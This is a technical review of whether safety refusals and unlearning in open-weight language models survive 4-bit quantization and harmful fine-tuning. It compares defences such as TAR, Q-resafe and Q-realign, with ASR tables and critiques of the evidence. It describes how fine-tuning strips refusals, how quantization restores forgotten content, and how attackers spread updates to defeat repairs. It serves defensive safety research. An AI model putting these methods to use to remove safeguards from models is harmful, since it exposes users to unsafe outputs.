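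Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that RepNoise did not withstand their fine-tuning attacks. Their method, TAR, simulates such attacks during training. At each step, it fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then uses the gradient at the copy's weights to update the original, while a second loss preserves ordinary ability. Bakman and colleagues simulated fine-tuning in a similar way for the opposite purpose, to make models that fail after one harmless training step.

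TAR's resistance to fine-tuning depends heavily on the objective used in its simulated attacks. When the objective was to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, and the attacker then recovered. Rewarding uncertain predictions instead eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated training.

TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, defends against an attacker who fine-tunes the weights, for example for 500 steps, by simulating attacks during training. A developer could add rounding or pruning to the simulated attacks. TAR already passes gradients through an attack using the same approximation that quantization-aware training uses for rounding. There is no strong reason to expect a model trained against only one kind of change to resist the other.

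### Projection on a quantized model

*Safe LoRA* (2024) assumes that some directions in the weights are safer than others, and corrects the update after fine-tuning. For each layer, it builds a projection matrix $C$ from the difference between the chat and base models' weights, much like the alignment direction in *AsFT*. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which tests the method, explains that the projection $CBA$ replaces the LoRA update $BA$ in layers where the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold. This requires no data or further training.

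Le applied it to both of the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat models. Projection cut ASR from 89.4% to 0.19% in the full-precision model and from 83.7% to 0.19% in the GPTQ-quantized copy. A variant that prunes some of the updates did about as well, with ASRs of 0.38% and 0%. The summaries' word overlap with the reference summaries rose from 41.2 to 45.2 at full precision and fell slightly, from 44.4 to 44.1, in the quantized model.

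So a projection computed from unquantized weights still works when the underlying model is quantized, which Le had thought doubtful. But the projection doesn't change the rounding error $E$. It only takes the model's weights from $W + E + BA$ to $W + E + CBA$. Le didn't report ASR for the quantized model before fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether projection repairs damage from rounding. There was probably little to repair, since the final model complied with only about one request in 500.

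Projecting the rounding error itself would be a more direct test. But the corrected weights would no longer lie on the 4-bit grid, so the correction would have to be stored in a separate, higher-precision adapter.

### Extra safety training and zeroth-order refinement

Liu and colleagues approach the problem from the compression side, with a method that could in principle help against both. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by ten steps of "zeroth-order" refinement, which estimates the gradient without computing any derivatives. The software picks a random direction $v$, measures the safety loss $f$ a small distance $\beta$ to either side of the current weights, and computes

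$$\hat g = \frac{f(W + \beta v) - f(W - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v.$$

If the loss is 1.02 on one side and 0.98 on the other, the model moves towards the lower side. Averaged over many random directions, these steps follow the gradient of a smoothed loss:

$$f_\beta(W) = \mathbb{E}_v\, f(W + \beta v) \approx f(W) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\operatorname{tr} H,$$

where $H$ is now the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, and $\operatorname{tr} H$ is its total curvature. Minimizing the smoothed loss therefore favours flat regions. Suppose two models both have zero loss, but the curvature along some direction is 1 in one and 100 in the other. Noise of size 0.1 in that direction raises their losses by 0.005 and 0.5.

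A flatter loss should also reduce first-order effects such as those Kaya found. For losses of the form $-\log p$, the curvature near a minimum is roughly the average squared gradient, so when the loss is flat, small weight changes have little effect on individual refusals.

Liu and colleagues prove that one such step reduces the average harm from random noise if the step is small and ordinary training has fully converged. A model probably hasn't fully converged after 100 training steps. The scale of the smoothing also matters. They tried values of $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.003, while a typical 4-bit rounding error is about 0.0019. At the smallest value, the curvature term is about 360 times weaker than it would be if $\beta$ matched the rounding error.

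The table shows the attack success rate (ASR, %) at each stage for different choices of layers to refine. All columns except the last two use the HarmBench classifier.

| Model | Unchanged | Strong weight noise | 4-bit weights | 4-bit, Llama Guard 3 | 4-bit, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7 | 16.7 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Extra safety training | 6.7 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 13.7 |
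| + refinement, all layers | 6.7 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| + refinement, most sensitive layers | 7.0 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| + refinement, layers chosen by SNIP | 7.0 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| + refinement, layers chosen by Wanda | 7.0 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 12.0 | 16.0 |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement, cutting the 4-bit model's ASR by 12 points and reducing the increase caused by rounding from 10.3 points to 2.3. Refining all layers removed the remaining 2.3 points, about seven replies in 300.

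That last improvement is hard to attribute to flatness. A flatter model should also resist random noise better, but refining all layers left ASR under weight noise unchanged at 12.0%. It changed perplexity only from 9.4069 to 9.4067, so the model's ordinary predictions hardly changed. Ten steps also try at most 80 random directions in a model with 8 billion weights.

A simpler explanation is that the improvement came from a lucky rounding error. Even a tiny update pushes some weights across a rounding boundary, changing the quantized model's rounding error slightly, and Kaya found that different errors of the same size can shift compliance by several points. Refining the layers chosen by SNIP or Wanda raised the 4-bit ASR by 2.3 and 4.7 points, changes at least as large as the improvement. Liu and colleagues found that the refinement gave a lower ASR than ten more steps of ordinary training,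 but that doesn't rule out luck. Repeating the refinement with several random seeds would help, as would a control that adds a random update of the same size.

Liu and colleagues did not attack any of these models with fine-tuning. Other papers provide some evidence, but only for ordinary safety training. Rosati and colleagues found that extra training on 10,000 harmful questions with refusals gave Llama-2-7B-Chat no protection against harmful fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that Llama models with extra safety training lost most of their refusals after aggressive benign training.

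These experiments used different models and scorers, but the contrast is large. A likely reason is that extra safety training increases the refusal margin. If rounding lowers the margin by 1, a model whose margin has been raised from 0.5 to 3 still refuses. But someone fine-tuning the model can keep training until the margin is gone. A defence can therefore work well against rounding without fixing any weakness that fine-tuning exploits.

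### Forgotten content returns after quantization

Unlearning allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have tested it against both fine-tuning and compression. A developer might use it to remove copyrighted books or private information from a model. The usual method trains the model to assign low probability to the unwanted text, with a second loss to preserve its performance on other text.

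Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested models that had learned and then unlearned the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. With unlearning methods that preserved ordinary ability, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. One model's score for reproducing passages from the books rose from 13.0 to 75.6, compared with 85.3 for a quantized model that had never unlearned anything. Eight-bit quantization changed little, and AWQ and GPTQ were no better than plain 4-bit rounding at keeping the knowledge from returning.

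Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the update. Developers use low learning rates for unlearning to avoid harming the rest of the model, so most weights round to the same value as before. But, as with harmful fine-tuning, rounding should preserve the average update and only add noise. If the content comes back, the forgetting probably depended on a precise arrangement of weights that the noise disrupted. Under either explanation, a larger update should survive better, and it did when the team used a higher learning rate on selected parts of the network. The score for reproducing passages was 16.6 before quantization and 16.4 after, though some models lost other abilities.

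One experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to testing Vaccine and RepNoise under quantization. They used RMU, which pushes activations on unwanted text towards a random direction, much as RepNoise does. They tested it alone and with latent adversarial training, which, like Vaccine, trains the model against harmful changes to its activations. Adding the adversarial training did little to stop the content from returning. After quantization, the score for reproducing the books rose from 14.2 to 50.5 with RMU alone, and from 11.7 to 43.0 with both.

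However, this is a poor stand-in for a working defence. Before quantization, both models scored zero on questions about material they were supposed to remember, and quantization raised those scores to about 40. The training had damaged the models more generally, and quantization undid some of that damage along with the forgetting.

### Methods tested against both

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, tested unlearning against both compression and fine-tuning, a comparison that is missing for refusal. They made models unlearn the Harry Potter books using several optimizers, the rules that turn a loss into weight updates. They then tested models from the same set-ups separately under 4-bit quantization with GPTQ and after 100 steps of training on the forgotten text. This "relearning" is the counterpart of harmful fine-tuning.

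The baseline was Adam, the standard optimizer. With zeroth-order training, the least forgotten content came back after quantization and after relearning. Randomized smoothing, which uses ordinary gradients but adds noise to the weights during training, also beat Adam on both tests. Optimizers that keep just the sign of each gradient helped against quantization but only occasionally against relearning.

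To test whether different optimizers reach the same region of weight space, Lang and colleagues blended the weights of two unlearned models at a time in different proportions. Blends of an Adam model and a sign-based model behaved much like either one, so both probably lie in the same flat region, but blends with the zeroth-order model did not behave this way. Moving to a different region may make a model resist relearning, while resistance to rounding seems possible without such a move.

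With zeroth-order training, the model forgot less to begin with and kept less of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. The team therefore alternated between 20 steps of Adam and 20 zeroth-order steps. This hybrid made the model forget well. On both tests, it beat Adam and a method designed to find flat regions. The forgetting also lasted when the model was retrained on related text that it was allowed to remember, which is closer to benign fine-tuning.

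Flatness may be only part of the reason. Lang and colleagues allowed learning rates up to five times as high for the zeroth-order and hybrid methods as for the standard ones. They also trained with those methods for up to 1,000 steps, compared with one pass through the data for the standard methods. The zeroth-order and hybrid models may therefore have moved further from their original weights, which Zhang and colleagues found protects against quantization. Matching the size of the updates across methods would separate the two explanations.

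### How far does forgetting resemble refusal?

Unlearning and safety training both suppress something a model can already do, usually without deleting the ability, and a short period of training can undo either. The results of Lang and colleagues are therefore encouraging for refusal, though they did not study safety training.

But compression affects unlearning and refusal very differently. Four-bit rounding brought back most of the forgotten content, while it usually changes refusal rates by only a few points, in either direction. If rounding erased every small update, it would erase refusal too. Tests on unlearning therefore probably overstate how much protection a defence must provide against ordinary quantization. They may also understate how hard it is to resist harmful fine-tuning, because a model has to recover a book's details to relearn it, but may only need to start its responses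 differently to stop refusing.

The closest case to refusal is an unlearning method that teaches a model to answer "I do not know the answer" to questions about particular famous people. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it cut the question-answering score from 76.4 to 25.7. The score for filling in blanks about the same people fell only from 85.9 to 76.6, so the model had learned to decline questions about facts it still knew, much as safety training teaches it to decline harmful requests. 4-bit quantization then raised the question-answering score to 47.3, recovering about two-fifths of the loss.

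That is a much larger loss than most 4-bit chat models show on harmful requests, perhaps because the model had to learn a new distinction. Nothing in pretraining separates the chosen celebrities from the others, whereas Lee and colleagues found that even base models separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusals may survive rounding better when they rely on a distinction the model already makes, whatever defence the developer adds.

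## Do defences against compression also work against fine-tuning?

Defences against compression probably do little to prevent damage from later fine-tuning, though hardly anyone has tested this directly. Most of them preserve a model's behaviour during weight rounding, but they don't stop anyone from later training the model to comply with harmful requests. A few can repair a model that fine-tuning has already damaged, but the repaired model may be just as easy to damage again.

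### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

If refusal depends on certain weights, the simplest defence is to leave them unrounded. *Q-resafe* tests this without any training. It ranks the original model's weights by SNIP score, an estimate of the effect of deleting each one, then keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits.

This removed nearly all of the damage that the paper found with AWQ. Under the sampling setting in which AWQ raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR to 42.4%, the protected copy's ASR was 25.0%, about the same as the original's 25.1%. Averaged over six sampling settings, ASR was 24.6% for the original, 36.4% with AWQ and 25.0% with protection. The same averages for Gemma-7B-Instruct were 9.7%, 15.9% and 10.3%.

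The protection takes a lot of memory, though. The method selects 60% of the weights by default, and the paper gives no other figure for this test. Storing those at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits takes an average of 11.2 bits per weight, so this "4-bit" copy would be larger than an ordinary 8-bit one. Kaya found no clear net shift towards compliance at 8 bits, so rounding all the weights to 8 bits might be a defence that takes less memory.

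The reason the protection worked is also uncertain, because rounding error may not have caused most of AWQ's damage in these tests. For example, if the AWQ copies refused less because of the software they ran in, a mixed-precision copy might have avoided the problem by running in different software.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* proposes a score that suits rounding better. For a weight $\theta$ it is

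$$S(\theta) = I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(\theta),$$

where $I$ is the average squared gradient of the loss, measured on the harmful requests in AdvBench for $I_{\text{safe}}$ and on the everyday instructions in Dolly for $I_{\text{gen}}$. The default value of $\beta$ is 1.

SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight, which suits deletion, but rounding errors don't grow in proportion to the weight. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 has the same SNIP score as a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.2, but an equal rounding error changes the loss ten times as much in the second case. The subtraction is also an improvement, because without it the highest-scoring weights mostly serve language in general, as Wei and colleagues found.

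The team added a similar score for fairness, kept the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and quantized the rest with AWQ. Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI are sets of English requests that a model should refuse. The Korean and Arabic columns come from MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages.

| Model | Version | ASR (%), Do-Not-Answer | ASR (%), HEx-PHI | Safe replies (%), Korean | Safe replies (%), Arabic |
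|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | Original | 5.4 | 9.3 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| | AWQ | 8.0 | 8.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| | AWQ, protected | 6.6 | 9.3 | 54.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | 6.1 | 9.7 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| | AWQ | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| | AWQ, protected | 4.3 | 7.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Original | 3.2 | 12.7 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| | AWQ | 3.6 | 14.0 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
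| | AWQ, protected | 3.3 | 10.0 | 90.1 | 89.1 |

AWQ did little harm in English, so the protection had little to prevent. In Korean and Arabic, the protected copy of Llama gave far more safe replies than the original. Preserving weights can't explain this, because at best it preserves the original's behaviour. Either rounding the other 40% happened to make the model more cautious, or something else in the test changed. The judge also had a category for irrelevant and nonsensical replies, so safe replies could rise without an equal fall in harmful ones.

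Protecting only 20% of Llama's weights gave an ASR of 4.8% on Do-Not-Answer, close to the 4.3% from protecting 60%. This doesn't show that safety depends on a small set of weights, because plain AWQ hadn't raised Llama's ASR on that test. At every share tested, SNIP gave a lower ASR than the new score on Do-Not-Answer but a higher one on HEx-PHI, so neither score was consistently better.

Neither paper's main experiments include a control that keeps a random 60% of the weights at 16 bits. Leaving any 60% unrounded reduces the Euclidean norm of the total rounding error by about 37%, assuming similar errors throughout, so some of the benefit could come from rounding fewer weights, regardless of which ones the method selects.

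### Why training gets around protected weights

Keeping selected weights at 16 bits seems to protect safety training from rounding. But when Wei and colleagues froze two-thirds of a model's weights, fine-tuning on 100 benign examples still removed most refusals. Unlike rounding, fine-tuning can adjust the unprotected weights to compensate for the protected ones.

To first order, the refusal margin changes by

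$$\Delta m \approx \sum_{i \in U} g_i D_i,$$

where $U$ is the set of unprotected weights, $g_i$ is the gradient of the margin and $D_i$ is the change in weight $i$. Suppose the protected weights account for 90% of the squared length of $g$. The typical effect of random rounding errors on the rest is then $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32%, of what it would be without protection.

A training step that follows the gradient loses even more of its effect, because it changes the margin in proportion to $\sum_{i \in U} g_i^2$, which is 10% of the unprotected value. Fine-tuning can make up the difference with ten such steps, or one step ten times as large, but rounding has no equivalent of taking more steps.

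Lee and colleagues saw signs of this compensation as they froze more of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, up to 28 of 32. The total size of the harmful update fell to 0.55 times its unrestricted size, but the average update to each matrix still being trained grew to 1.57 times its unrestricted size. Freezing all but the last one or two layers did help in two OLMo-2 models, which still refused 33% to 96% of harmful requests. The other four models refused at most 13%.

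Keeping a weight at 16 bits doesn't freeze it. Someone who downloads the protected copy can still train any of its weights, so this defence resists fine-tuning even less than the freezing experiments suggest.

### Retraining the quantized model

The main method in *Q-resafe* repairs a model after quantization. The software sends each prompt $x$ to both the original and the quantized model. It labels the original's reply $y_w$ as preferred and the quantized model's reply $y_l$ as rejected, without anyone judging which is safer. It then trains the quantized model with the DPO loss

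$$L = -\log \operatorname{s}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_Q(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_Q(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\operatorname{s}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $Q_0$ is the quantized model before repair, $Q$ is the model during repair and $\beta$ is now a constant that scales the preference. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is $\log 2$. It falls as the original's reply becomes more likely relative to the quantized model's own.

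Training changes only a LoRA adapter $AB$. Every 1,000 steps, the software recomputes the SNIP scores, selects the top-scoring 60% of weights and uses them to decide which entries of $A$ and $B$ to update. It rounds the product $AB$ to the quantized model's format and adds it to the weights. The repair therefore stays in low precision, unlike the version that keeps selected weights at 16 bits.

The table shows results for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat as the team varied the share of weights selected for updates. MT-Bench rates the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10.

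| Weights selected | ASR (%) | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no repair) | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The rise to 42.2% came from selecting no weights, which means making no repair. It doesn't prove that identifying safety-critical weights is crucial, though the paper treats it as proof. Updating every weight, without any selection, worked best. Updating more weights also gave better ordinary answers, so selection saved time in this test but wasn't needed to protect utility.

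In the 20% row, updating a fifth of the weights recovered about 70% of the possible improvement, so the score may well locate weights that are useful for repair. But if the 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues found were enough, updating more than 20% should hardly improve the results further. The runs that updated more weights also took longer, and there was no comparison with a random fifth of the weights.

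The actual share of weights changed is also uncertain. The paper's formula applies the selection to the product $AB$, but its algorithm applies it to $A$ and $B$ separately. One entry of $A$ affects a whole row of the product, so the adapter can change weights outside the selected set. A successful repair also does not show where the damage was, because training can restore refusal through weights that were never damaged.

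Ordinary DPO on all the adapter's weights did about as well as the selective method. Both reached an ASR of 2.4% when starting from a QLoRA model, and they reached 1.5% and 1.6% when starting from an LLM-QAT model. Supervised training left ASRs of 26.9% and 12.4% on the same two models. The safety gains therefore seem to come from preference training on the original model's replies, while selecting weights cut the time to between an eighth and a third.

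### Did the repaired model resist fine-tuning?

An appendix to *Q-resafe* has results that look like a test of this. With 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 80.3% for the full-precision Llama and 14.1% for the 4-bit Q-resafe model. For Gemma, the figures were 70.0% and 11.0%. After ten passes through the obedience examples, the figures for Llama were 68.2% and 13.6%.

The team almost certainly did not repair the models before training them on the harmful examples. If it had, these figures would be remarkable. The appendix describes fine-tuning a model before quantization, but its figures for the other quantizers nearly all match the paper's main assessment, in which those methods trained on the same examples during quantization. Q-resafe's 1.8% figure for benign data also matches the repair experiment above, in which the repair itself used that data.

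The training therefore probably came before or during the repair. The results also look more like those of a repair, because going from 10 to 100 harmful examples raised Llama's ASR only from 13.5% to 14.1%, far less than with QLoRA. A repair that always imitates the original model should produce similar results however bad the quantized model was at the start.

Q-resafe also uses the examples differently from the compared methods. It takes only the prompts and generates both replies in each preference pair itself. If the original model refuses a harmful prompt, that refusal becomes the preferred reply, so Q-resafe trains the model to refuse the same requests that the compared methods train it to answer. A low ASR under those conditions is weak evidence of how the repaired model would behave if someone trained it on compliant answers.

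### Choosing a favourable rounding error

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, try to prevent the loss during quantization instead of repairing it later. They leave the original weights alone and adjust a transformation $T$ in each layer:

$$Wx = (WT)(T^{-1}x).$$

At full precision $T$ cancels out, but it changes the values the quantizer rounds. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.1 and a weight is 0.34. Rounding gives 0.3, an error of −0.04. If $T$ doubles the weight while the grid stays the same, 0.68 rounds to 0.7, which corresponds to 0.35 on the old scale, an error of +0.01. Adjusting $T$ is therefore a way to search among possible rounding errors. Kaya found that errors of the same size can move compliance in different directions, so this search could find less harmful ones.

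Existing methods choose $T$ to keep the model's outputs close to the original's. Wee and colleagues use a contrastive loss, which also pushes the quantized model away from the base model that existed before chat training:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{top}}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_Q) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}_{\text{diff}}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_Q).$$

The first term covers the 500 tokens most likely under the chat model, and the second covers the 500 tokens for which the chat and base models' predictions differ most. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.75 and calibrated on 128 passages of ordinary text, with no harmful requests.

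This loss favours exaggerating what chat training changed, not just preserving it. Suppose a reply can only open by refusing or complying, and the chat model refuses with probability 0.9 and the base model with probability 0.1. A quantized model that copies the chat model exactly has a loss of −1.32, while one that refuses with probability 0.96 has a lower loss, −1.90. According to the paper's appendix, an exact copy is optimal when $\alpha$ is 1, but in this example the model that refuses more has the lower loss at that value too. In practice, the team can adjust only $T$, which limits how far the model can drift.

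They rounded weights and activations to 4 bits and tested the models mainly on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 62.6% before quantization. After quantization, it scored 57.5% with only the first term of the loss and 60.1% with the full loss, so the contrast recovered about half of the drop. Their method beat the strongest competing quantizer by 0.8 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.7 on Mistral-7B.

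The 60.1% is also the best result among several settings. It came from setting $\alpha$ to 0.75, while 0.5 gave 58.1% and 1.0 gave 59.0%. Multiple-choice answers show whether a model can recognise the safer option, not whether it will refuse to write something harmful. In the main text's comparison of refusal on Qwen2-7B, this method gave the lowest ASR on AdvBench of those tested.

The main experiments don't train the quantized models further. There is no obvious reason to expect the method to resist later fine-tuning, since it selects a rounding error and leaves the full-precision function unchanged. It also wouldn't repair damage from earlier fine-tuning, because if the chat model had been harmfully fine-tuned, the loss would help preserve its compliance with harmful requests.

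### Using quantization to repair fine-tuning damage

Q-realign, the method of Tan and colleagues, avoids that problem by taking its idea of safety from the original model. They began by measuring how fine-tuning changes activations. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a prompt and computed

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}} \rVert}{\text{average distance of a prompt from its own group's mean}}.$$

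If the two group means are 6 apart and prompts typically lie 2 from their group's mean, $S$ is 3. If the means move to 4 apart and the typical distance from a prompt to its group's mean grows to 4, $S$ falls to 1, and the groups overlap much more.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, $S$ was high in the middle and later layers. Fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered it in most layers, and including more harmful examples lowered it further. In another test, the model wrote replies directly from intermediate layers. From about layer 20 of 32, the original model refused nearly every harmful request. After fine-tuning with a larger share of harmful data, it refused fewer than 20% even from layer 30.

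Tan and colleagues conjecture that the model refuses less often because harmful and harmless requests become harder to separate. They try to restore the separation by quantizing with the loss described earlier, which pushes harmful prompts further onto the harmful side of a linear classifier at each layer. The table shows ASR (%) for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning, by the share of harmful examples in the data.

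| Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 3.1 | 40.4 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 51.0 | 37.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 2.5 | 36.7 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 41.0 | 30.5 |
| Safety prompt added at test time | 1.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 12.7 |
| Q-realign, 8-bit | 0.8 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 7.6 |

Q-realign also worked on other models. With 10% harmful data, it cut ASR from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama's ASR was 13.6%, far below the 44.2% after fine-tuning alone. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well lowered ASR to 2.9%, but the lower ASR is not a real gain in safety, because the text became less coherent and MMLU fell to 28.4%.

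Among the comparison methods, Safe LoRA did poorly here. But Le found that it restored almost all refusals, so its success seems to depend heavily on the setting. Leaving the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adding it afterwards achieved most of Q-realign's improvement without changing any weights after training. Much of the original behaviour was apparently still available after fine-tuning, and both methods brought it out.

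The classifier results of Lee and colleagues point the same way. After harmful fine-tuning, most harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones, but both groups had often moved to the same side of the classifier's fixed dividing line. In 49 of 72 cases, the classifier labelled no more than 60% of prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that Q-realign may work more by moving harmful requests back to where the later layers respond with a refusal than by separating requests that the model had confused.

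Moving activations is not always enough to restore refusals. When Lee and colleagues wrote the original refusal direction back into the damaged layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the model recovered few refusals. Q-realign may do better because it makes changes throughout the network, along a different direction in each layer. But pushing activations toward the harmful side could also make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and MMLU wouldn't reveal this. One repair Lee and colleagues tested restored refusal to 98% but also made the model refuse 66% of harmless requests.

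### Repairing past damage and resisting new damage

Tan and colleagues show that Q-realign can repair a fixed model, but they don't fine-tune the repaired models again. They therefore don't test resistance, which has to hold while someone keeps changing the model, possibly with knowledge of the defence.

Other repairs work without quantization. *SLDR* (2026) lists Antidote among existing repairs. After fine-tuning, Antidote prunes weights associated with harmful behaviour, so like Q-realign it uses a targeted form of compression to restore safety. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that training on a single safe example returned several Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to their earlier level of safety, even after fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. It attributes this to safety gradients that lie in a small number of directions.

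The ease of these repairs gives no reason to expect the repaired models to resist harmful fine-tuning. If one example can raise the refusal margin on hundreds of requests, a few examples of compliance can probably lower it again. The original models had full safety training and still lost most refusals after a short round of harmful fine-tuning. There is no clear reason why a repair that aims to reproduce the original model's behaviour would make the repaired model more resistant than the original.

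Even without a second round of training, a repair's success can depend on how the harmful fine-tuning was done. Lee and colleagues removed the two largest directions from each harmful LoRA update. When the fine-tuning was short and changed only the attention matrices, this brought refusal back to between 76% and 100% in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after three passes through the harmful data, but only 35% after eight. When the attacker deliberately spread the update over more directions, removing the largest two recovered nothing.

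Whether a repair is enough depends on who controls the model. Tan and colleagues consider a company that fine-tunes a model and offers it only through an online service. The company could run Q-realign after every round of fine-tuning. Each run takes about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. Users can't access the weights, so they can't undo the repair by training. But someone who downloads a repaired 4-bit copy can train a new adapter on it the same day, and the developer can't repair the result.
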